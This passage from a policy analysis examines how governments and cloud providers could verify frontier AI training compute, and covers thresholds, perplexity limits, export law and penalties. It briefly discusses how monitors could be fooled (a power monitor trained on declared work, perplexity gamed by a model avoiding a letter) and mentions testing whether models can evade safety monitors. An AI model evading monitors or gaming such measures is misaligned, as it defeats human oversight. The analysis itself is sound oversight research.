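4. At the end of the run, the verifier, which may be the provider or a regulator, sends a new random number. The chip signs it together with the fingerprint and the count, so the developer can't reuse an old report.
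5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, and the fingerprint against that of the software it has approved. If both match, it can accept the count, for example 4 × 10^25 operations, without seeing the model.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that developers and providers had yet to validate these techniques fully in commercial use, and that researchers had explored training less than the auditing of finished models. Other limits would remain even with better engineering. A proof covers only the chips that take part, so an accurate report about one cluster reveals nothing about a second, undeclared one. Someone also has to check that the counting program counts correctly, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the chip ran the approved version.

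Confidential computing also moves trust to the chip's manufacturer, which issues the certificates. For most rented AI chips this is Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI and agreed to invest in Anthropic. The public must also trust the owner of the building. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. A developer that trains in its own data center has the physical access needed for such an attack.

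Cryptographic proofs avoid relying on the manufacturer, but they still require a lot of computation. FlashProve, a prototype by Anthropic and outside collaborators, proves that a specific model produced a given answer, but it doesn't cover training. It needs about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). If a proof of training had the same overhead, a run on 38,000 chips would need about 2.7 million to finish in the same time.

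### Workload logs and outside audits

Another method is to audit the developer's own records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose this as a way for AI companies to show that they are deliberately slowing their development of more capable models. Both work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

The company would first log every job on its chips, recording the chip type, chip-hours and time. For research jobs, it would also record the owner's name, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs they started. For inference jobs, it would also record the model, the account that used it and whether the output went into training.

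AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate work that makes models more capable from everything else, and convert hours on different chips into a common unit. In one illustrative result, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle. The company would publish such a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. It would pick these projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be chosen. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

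According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, an auditor has to establish that the compute it can see was used as claimed and that there is no other compute. Logs help with the first task but can't establish the second, because a company that hides a cluster will also leave it out of the logs. Cloud providers' bills would be valuable here, since an auditor could compare the total chip-hours billed by all providers with the total in the logs.

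Dean and Larsen argue that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. They estimate that with additional safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. This figure is based on reasoning rather than a trial, and in the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they are not very confident in any of the details.

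Even if the figure is right, an error of 6% could hide a particular training run, though it would hardly affect a check on whether a company has cut its capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 20%. If the error is a share of total compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them. At 34% utilization, those chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 57 days.

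The auditor's independence also matters. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel that punishes false statements, first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and later in financial disclosures or under a specific regulation. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully themselves. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that it would not catch a conspiracy that the company's leaders didn't know about.

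### Satellite images and power use

Some evidence is available without the company's help. Analysts can use satellite images of a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations to estimate its maximum power, and from that its number of chips. Each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 38,000 of them draw about 53 megawatts. A cluster that size would use about 350 times as much energy per day as the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, for which Ansari cites about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data center by its heat.

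This evidence is useful for finding hidden capacity, which logs don't help with, but a full data center looks much the same from above during training and inference. A brief by the United Nations (2025) lists both the amount of compute and its allocation among the things that governments can verify now or soon. Governments are much closer to being able to verify the amount than the allocation.

Power meters can provide more information about how the chips are used, but someone has to install and protect them. A utility's billing meter takes readings far too rarely for the building-wide method described earlier. The single-chip monitor that Kimpson tested flagged at least 99.9% of time windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the monitor was recording the declared work, the monitor could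 treat training as normal and fail to flag it. An inspector would therefore have to witness the recording.

Other designs also need people on site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a way for an operator to prove to an auditor that it ran no undeclared work on a cluster. The auditor has to check that the operator couldn't have tampered with the evidence and that the evidence is consistent with the operator's claims. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that could be added to existing AI hardware and would disclose only facts agreed in advance, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure that the devices were correctly wired. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that such tools are not ready to deploy. For now, monitoring has to rely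 mostly on inspectors and ordinary records.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well its behavior matches what people intend. Smaller-scale research would continue, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports.

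Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. But the article also reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month." This is good evidence that the delay is real, because a company can face legal action for a false statement in a prospectus, but it does not establish the dates.

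Anthropic has used chips from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and these providers could fill part of this gap. Each could confirm how many chips it had allocated to Anthropic, and whether thousands of them were working on a single job in November and December. None could confirm that Anthropic had planned to start in November, or why it changed its plans.

Because the research is continuing, even the first question is hard to answer. Suppose one provider saw the equivalent of 20,000 H100s training together for six weeks. At 34% utilization, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold and about a quarter of 10^26. This could be a research experiment, further training of an existing model or the start of the run that Anthropic said it had postponed. The provider couldn't tell which without seeing the code.

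At present, the providers also have almost no one to report to. The Stored Communications Act probably prevents them from giving Anthropic's records to the US government without the company's consent, and no US rule requires them to report a domestic customer's training run. If Anthropic consented, they could send a statement to CAISI or an auditor.

A mandate that covered domestic customers would produce stronger evidence. If all four providers had to report large runs and none reported one before January, Anthropic could have trained the model on their chips only if at least one provider had missed the run or broken the law. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, but SpaceX competes with it and would have little reason to hide a run for it.

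A law requiring developers to report training runs would give officials Anthropic's own account of its runs. The European Commission, for example, could compare the notice required by the AI Act with Anthropic's announcement, but both would come from Anthropic.

Only Anthropic has records of the original plan and the reasons for changing it, so confirming them requires someone with access to its documents and staff. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have roughly the access of an employee. If these evaluators could examine the planning documents and publish what they found, they could confirm the plan and the reasons for the change, which cloud providers can't do.

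A confirmed start date would not tell the public much of what it might want to know. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. To show a larger slowdown, Anthropic would have to let outsiders verify how much compute its research uses, which is the purpose of the workload logs. After an earlier slowdown by Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler similarly told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

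### Comparing providers' reports with independent measurements

A trial could show whether ownership ties lead cloud providers to report falsely. Inspectors would measure power and network traffic at a sample of data centers for a year and compare the large training runs they found with those the providers reported. They would count unreported runs separately for developers in which the provider had a stake and for other customers. Inspectors would have to keep the sampled sites secret from the providers, who might otherwise report carefully only there.

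If omissions were rare and equally common in both groups, a voluntary scheme based on customer consent would deserve more trust than its critics give it. If providers left out more of their partners' runs, governments would have good reason to demand penalties and some form of separation. The trial would need many runs, since even a true omission rate of about 10% could produce no omissions in a sample of 30. Too few models exceed 10^26 FLOP to provide a large enough sample, so the inspectors would have to include smaller runs.

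## How well each keeps up with technical change

Supporters of cooperation expect it to adapt faster than law, because a provider can rewrite a contract clause or retrain a classifier without waiting for a legislature. Adapting quickly matters more when rules soon go out of date, and the most common rule, a fixed compute threshold, is becoming outdated quickly.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家) says some took much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that the total for each model includes the later stages of training. A model below 10^26 is not a "frontier model" under California's SB 53, so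 the law doesn't require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases one. The disclosure also casts doubt on outside counts of models above the threshold, such as Epoch AI's extrapolation of about 30 by the start of 2027. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms and better data let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured this by training small models with combinations of the model designs and datasets published each year from 2019 to 2025, then comparing their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

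If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 a year. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would then take 10^25 in less than four years. The rate for large models could be quite different, since the biggest runs in the experiment used 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than the US threshold. Patel and Han also tested only published methods, and leading developers keep many of theirs secret.

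This forces a government to choose between lowering its threshold over time and raising it. A government worried about a known danger, such as help with making a virus, could keep covering models with that ability, but it would have to cut the threshold by almost half each year. Starting from 10^26, the threshold would fall to about 1.5 × 10^25 after three years. A government that wants notice of abilities nobody has seen before could instead keep covering only the largest runs. If Epoch AI's growth estimate holds, it would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year, from 10^26 to about 1.25 × 10^28 after three years.

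Developers have also changed how they divide their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI had roughly 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have occupied about half of them for three months. The company also needed chips for experiments and for inference, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute.

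More of the remaining compute now goes to reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more compute on each answer. The fourth measure, a set of coding tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

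SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward its threshold, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Neither law counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions, although a model that reasons for longer can often solve harder problems with the same weights.

Reinforcement learning also changes what a cloud provider can measure. Much of the work is generating attempts, which is inference, and a developer can do it on different chips from those that update the weights. A classifier that looks for steady activity and a regular rhythm across thousands of chips may therefore mistake part of a training run for ordinary inference. Providers can retrain their classifiers, but they need labeled examples of the new method, which developers have. A voluntary scheme would adapt quickly only if developers told providers how their training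 had changed. A mandate could adapt just as quickly if it required providers to detect large runs but let them choose how.

### Critics of compute thresholds and the first-filter reply

Critics of compute thresholds now have direct evidence that capable models can fall below the threshold. Raising it would leave out more of them, while lowering it would bring in many harmless models as chips become cheaper. Size is also a poor guide to capability among models above the threshold, because a smaller model with more reinforcement learning can be more capable than a larger one. A threshold may also encourage developers to stay just below it by moving compute from training to inference.

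McCandlish accepted much of this criticism. He said regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research, since AI is taking over more of the work on algorithms. Anthropic supported 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed Anthropic trains more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

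Defenders of thresholds reply that compute is only meant to be a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and that a regulator can then test what those models can do. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The filter can also be fairly inaccurate if developers who cross the threshold only have to file a short notice. The AI Act works roughly this way, because a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception.

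The reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. An unnecessary notice means a few days of paperwork for a developer, but officials may never examine a model the filter leaves out. The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. At 10^25 FLOP, a provider would have to watch for customers using about 3,800 H100s, instead of 38,000, for 90 days at 34% utilization. More companies can afford that many chips, so providers would have to check more declarations and investigate more false alarms.

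How far efficiency gains undermine monitoring also depends on which models are dangerous. backslashN called McCandlish's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only most of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have taken more than 10^26. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 and that methods developed since then had made training about three times as efficient. On those guesses, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match Fable 5.0. Anthropic could settle how much compute its most capable models took by publishing the figure for each model.

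### Perplexity as another yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed judging models by their perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. A language model works by assigning a probability to every possible next token. To calculate its log-perplexity, also called its loss, a tester runs it on N tokens of text that were not in its training data and averages the following:

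log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki reported that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of the company's own code, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a score of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

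Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on November 30 on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and suggested perplexity as the measure.

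The same data show how little time regulators may have. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an AI evaluation organization. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the earlier rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years, about as long as the Commerce Department took to propose its customer identification rule. At the recent rate, it would take less than five months.

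The recent rate comes from less than a year of data, and the text sample is small. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement. The acceleration also doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Pachocki attributes most of it to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation.

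#### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, including that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same log-perplexity, between 0.902 and 0.904, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower, and so better, log-perplexity of about 0.876, but scores only 137. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't limit the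 maximum. A limit on loss alone could also push developers toward smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances after pretraining, so the dispute is mainly about how much weight to give it. Kaplan would combine a score for the finished model's abilities, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside each company would verify the results.

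Developers could also manipulate perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite and it would comply with any limit. An auditor would notice this, but subtler tricks are possible. Some honest changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, would also make the measure ambiguous. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would have to read the training algorithms and datasets. They still support a limit, because it would slow development and the industry could improve the standard later.

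Comparing companies' scores is difficult because they test on different text and divide it into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test text and the same method of dividing it, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. But a developer that has the test text could train on it to get a better score without making a better model, or train against it to make the model appear weaker. For a legal limit, an independent body would have to keep the text secret and run the test itself.

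Capability tests go out of date too. METR estimates how long a human programmer would need for the tasks a model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had few left for setting an upper limit. A law based on a particular test would need revision about as often as one based on compute.

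### What a cloud provider could observe

If governments adopt these other measures, the choice between regulating providers and developers changes, because a provider can observe only some of them.

| Measure | What a cloud provider can observe |
|---|---|
| A customer's total compute | A firm upper limit from billing, and a closer estimate from chip counters or power use |
| Compute used for one model | An estimate, if the provider can separate that work from the customer's other jobs |
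| Division between training, experiments and inference | A rough estimate, less reliable for reinforcement learning |
| Perplexity | Nothing, because the test requires running the model on chosen text |
| Ability on benchmarks, or to evade monitors | Nothing before release; afterward, only what any user could test |
| How much AI speeds up research | Very little |

A provider could observe perplexity only if the developer handed over the model or ran the test in a form the provider could verify, so in practice the duty would fall on the developer. The same applies to the measures Kaplan prefers. US state lawmakers have already moved in this direction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, unlike SB 1047, put duties only on developers.

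Total compute per customer is the provider's most durable measure. It doesn't change when a developer moves chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning or from training to experiments, so a duty based on it, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would need less frequent revision than a threshold for a single run. The duty would still go out of date as algorithms improved, and the compute total wouldn't show what a customer's models could do. A regulator could use the total to decide which developers to question, then require them to provide perplexity and capability results.

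### How quickly rules and commitments have changed

The AI diffusion rule shows how unstable a law can be when the executive branch can make and withdraw it alone. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, in its last week in office. The rule put few limits on chip exports to close allies, capped exports to most other countries, and banned nearly all exports to those under arms embargoes. It also restricted exports of the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

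Companies were to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The rule nevertheless stayed on the books until the remote-access rule removed it in November 2026, and for those 18 months companies could not be sure what would replace it. The withdrawal, like the end of Executive Order 14110, reflected a change of policy under a new president rather than a discovery about AI, so it is weak evidence of how fast a regulator could respond to better algorithms.

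Law can also be too stable. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is far quicker than passing a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Even so, the threshold hasn't changed since lawmakers set it in 2024. A change is less urgent because the Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold.

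US states have moved faster than these examples suggest. New York adopted the RAISE Act only three months after California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 keeps both laws' transparency requirements and adds audits by outside firms, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The later states improved on earlier laws, but no state changed its own law when better evidence became available.

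#### Anthropic's pause commitments

Voluntary commitments are easier to change than laws, and the changes do not always improve safety. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

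This argument has some force, because a pause by one company delays dangerous models only if that company is ahead or its rivals follow. But Anthropic dropped the commitment because of competition, which already existed when it made the commitment, and a promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. Anthropic didn't need approval from a regulator or court to make the change. A cloud provider could abandon a voluntary monitoring clause just as easily if a large customer threatened to leave.

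In November, Anthropic used the same freedom to add restrictions instead, postponing pretraining of its next model and adopting a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt from the wait and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Still, the company introduced the wait within weeks and can change its length as it learns from the experiment. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. According to UA.News, he wrote in his essay that only law could ensure wide compliance, a concession from the head of a company that relies heavily on voluntary measures.

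### Leaving the details to an agency

A legislature can set lasting duties in a statute and let an agency adjust the details. The statute would require developers to report large training runs and providers to keep records and help check the reports, and it would set the consequences for failing to do so. The agency would set the threshold, the form of the report and the method of measurement, and review them on a fixed schedule.

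AI laws and bills differ in how easily they can be updated. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the Act's compute threshold. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset its compute threshold from 2027. SB 53 is weaker because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the legislature has to adopt them.

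The rules for counting operations matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to generate artificial data for it. The AI Act's preamble counts this second step, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not artificial data, so the developer could argue that its model is below the 10^26 threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for settling such questions consistently across companies and countries. It takes no position on where thresholds should be, which would suit an arrangement where a standards body defines how to count operations and a public agency sets the thresholds.

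An agency with delegated power to change the threshold may lack the staff to review it, or may loosen it under pressure from industry or a new government, as the diffusion rule's history suggests. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, US courts have also deferred less to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, so Congress would have to grant the power explicitly. Congress could reduce the risk of neglect or weakening by letting the agency lower the threshold quickly but raise it only after public comment, and by requiring it to publish an explanation whenever it leaves the threshold unchanged.

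Such a design would remove much of cooperation's advantage in speed. Providers could still choose detection methods, the area where they can adapt fastest, but neither they nor developers could drop the duty when it became expensive.

### What would settle the matter

Developers could provide most of the missing evidence about compute thresholds. For each model released since 2023, they could give a regulator the compute used in each stage of training, the model's perplexity on a shared secret text, and its results on a common set of capability tests. The regulator could then calculate which models each possible threshold would have covered at the time. If a threshold revised once a year would have covered nearly all the models with dangerous abilities and only a few dozen others, compute would remain a good first filter, and records from cloud providers would remain valuable. If it would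 have missed many of the dangerous models or covered hundreds of harmless ones, governments should rely mainly on duties to test and report, which only developers can carry out.

The dispute about speed is easier to test, because McCandlish's disclosure gave everyone the same new information on the same day. California's first recommendations on its definitions are due within weeks, the European Commission can amend its threshold at any time, and cloud providers can change their contracts without asking anyone. If providers introduce checks at 10^25 FLOP while officials are still consulting, and keep them after a large customer objects, that will be real evidence that cooperation adapts faster.

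## Whether the rules can be enforced

A monitoring rule that keeps up with technology still has to be enforceable. The government needs legal authority to impose the rule, a way to detect violations and a penalty large enough to deter them. It also needs jurisdiction over the relevant companies and data centers. The table shows how far each arrangement met these conditions in December 2026.

| | Cooperation by cloud providers | Mandate on cloud providers | Mandate on developers |
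|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A contract with customer consent is enough | Export law covers US chips abroad; routine reports on US customers would probably need a new statute | Clear in the EU, California and New York; no federal duty |
| Detection | Good records, if the provider looks at them | The same records, and officials can inspect the provider | Weak unless officials have other records to compare |
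| Penalty | Suspension, partly at the provider's expense | Fines and loss of access to chips | Up to 3% of turnover in the EU, about $1 million in the states |
| Reach | Customers of participating companies, in any country | Rented chips in the country, and US chips abroad | Rented and owned chips, if the developer is based in the jurisdiction or sells there |

### What existing US law allows

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report. Section 705 of the Act lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It isn't limited to any one kind of company, so a president could also use it to question cloud providers. But under the Stored Communications Act, officials can use an administrative subpoena to get only certain details about a customer, including name, address, connection times, type of service and means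 of payment. Detailed chip measurements would probably require a court order.

The reporting section also gives officials no power to stop a training run. Its use for AI is politically contentious. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Republicans and industry considered President Biden's use of the Act overreach, and that President Trump had not invoked it by the summer of 2026.

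Executive Order 13984, on identifying foreign cloud customers, relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Under the act, a president who has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad can investigate, regulate or block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. That power suits checks on foreign customers, but it would be a poor basis for monitoring a US developer that rents from a US provider, because the transaction may involve no foreign interest.

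Export control law is based on the movement and use of goods. Section 1753 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, as BIS (2025) explained in an earlier rule. The Act also covers some activities of US persons, such as helping with missiles or chemical weapons. It doesn't mention renting out computing power, and this omission caused the dispute over the remote-access rule of November 2026.

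### Is selling computing power an export?

In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider did not ship or transmit any "commodity, software, or technology to the user." A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. If a foreign customer took its computing results out of the country, the provider would not normally count as the exporter.

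Under the opinion, a provider would still need a license to send the customer controlled software or technical instructions, and a US provider could not knowingly assist certain weapons programs. In 2014, BIS reached the same view for a company whose customers used software in the cloud without downloading it. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on this position for nearly 20 years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

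The new rule avoids directly contradicting the earlier position by regulating the chips and treating a change in their use as a transfer. Legal 500 concludes that the rule substantially narrows that position but does not entirely overturn it. WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand the bureau's authority from controlling chips to controlling a service that foreign companies provide.

The bureau has a good textual argument. The 2018 Act defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so the item doesn't have to move. The facts have also changed since 2009. The company that requested the opinion said it could not see what customers ran, and that its system spread work over whatever machines were free. The bureau accepted that one set of access restrictions was impractical when nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.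 By contrast, a provider that assigns 40,000 chips to one customer knows which machines that customer uses.

The bureau weakened its own case by urging Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority, as WilmerHale points out. In its announcement, BIS (2026) also described the rule's text as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual origin as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

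The bureau's claim that its 50% limit on Chinese companies' remote use has applied since 2023 is harder to defend. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that the 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" in China but did not expressly include renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable." In May 2025, the bureau warned sellers about foreign data centers that trained models for Chinese companies, but only where the models were for weapons or military intelligence. A company that read this warning as permission for ordinary commercial work could argue that it lacked fair notice, which US courts require before an agency imposes a penalty.

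The requirement for new chip sales is therefore the easiest to defend in court, and penalties for past rentals are the hardest. An early ruling is unlikely because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from most of the usual judicial review. A company may be unable to challenge the rule in court until the bureau penalizes it.

### The bills before Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. The act would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, re-export and transfer. The bureau could issue licenses for remote access and penalize violations. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version. The Senate had not passed it by early December, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* still listed it among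 the proposals before Congress.

Similar language may become law through the annual defense bill. Eastland reported in Business Standard on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to it. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and includes provisions against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centers. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment.

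Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed this year's. In early December, a headline shown with Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* described support for the bill as tenuous. If the Overwatch Act's provisions pass, much of the dispute over future rentals abroad will lose its importance. None of the four bills would require a cloud provider to report a US developer's training run.

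The legal authority to impose duties on developers is simpler where a legislature has already acted. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are statutes, so officials don't have to stretch an older law to cover AI. Congress could override the two state laws, however. Cooperation with cloud providers needs the least legal authority, because a customer can consent in its contract to everything the provider will do.

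### Detection depends on agencies as well as sensors

The measurements described earlier determine what an inspector could find, but the office also needs enough staff to carry out inspections. Suppose developers report 40 training runs a year, the office can audit eight of them, chosen at random, and an audit has a 50% chance of exposing a false report. The chance of catching a particular false report is then 20% × 50%, or 10%. If the office could audit all 40, the chance would rise to 50% with no improvement in technology.

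CAISI, which tests models for the US government, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out its part of the Trump administration's AI action plan, Axios reports. That plan doesn't include auditing every large training run, so monitoring would add to that cost. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute told Axios that less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government. The European Commission has much stronger legal powers, but its enforcement unit is small too.

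Cloud providers' records matter most for developers that don't report at all, because an office that audits only submitted reports will never select an unreported run. Suppose audits and other inquiries have a 10% chance of exposing a hidden run, and a separate duty on cloud providers has a 60% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both miss the run is 90% × 40%, or 36%, so officials have a 64% chance of finding it. If the provider colludes with the developer, that chance falls back to 10%. The same happens if the developer owns the data center, unless owners have a separate duty and officials can check that they comply with it.

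### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if breaking it costs more on average than it gains:

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models. A firm with $68 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to about $2 billion. If it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine is only about $200 million.

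The gain depends on what an honest notice would lead to. If it would delay a model by a month, and the model would raise the firm's revenue by 10%, the firm would lose about $570 million in sales. Even the maximum fine would then deter the firm only if the chance of detection were above 28%. At the 64% chance in the earlier example, the expected fine would be $1.3 billion.

The EU bases the maximum fine on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favors companies that are growing quickly. A developer whose revenue rose from $10 billion to $68 billion would face a maximum of $300 million. But the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. If this developer earned a fifth of its revenue there, losing the market would cost it more than $1 billion a month.

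The maximum penalties elsewhere vary enormously:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected cost at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $200 million for a firm with $68 billion in revenue |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $100,000 to $300,000 |
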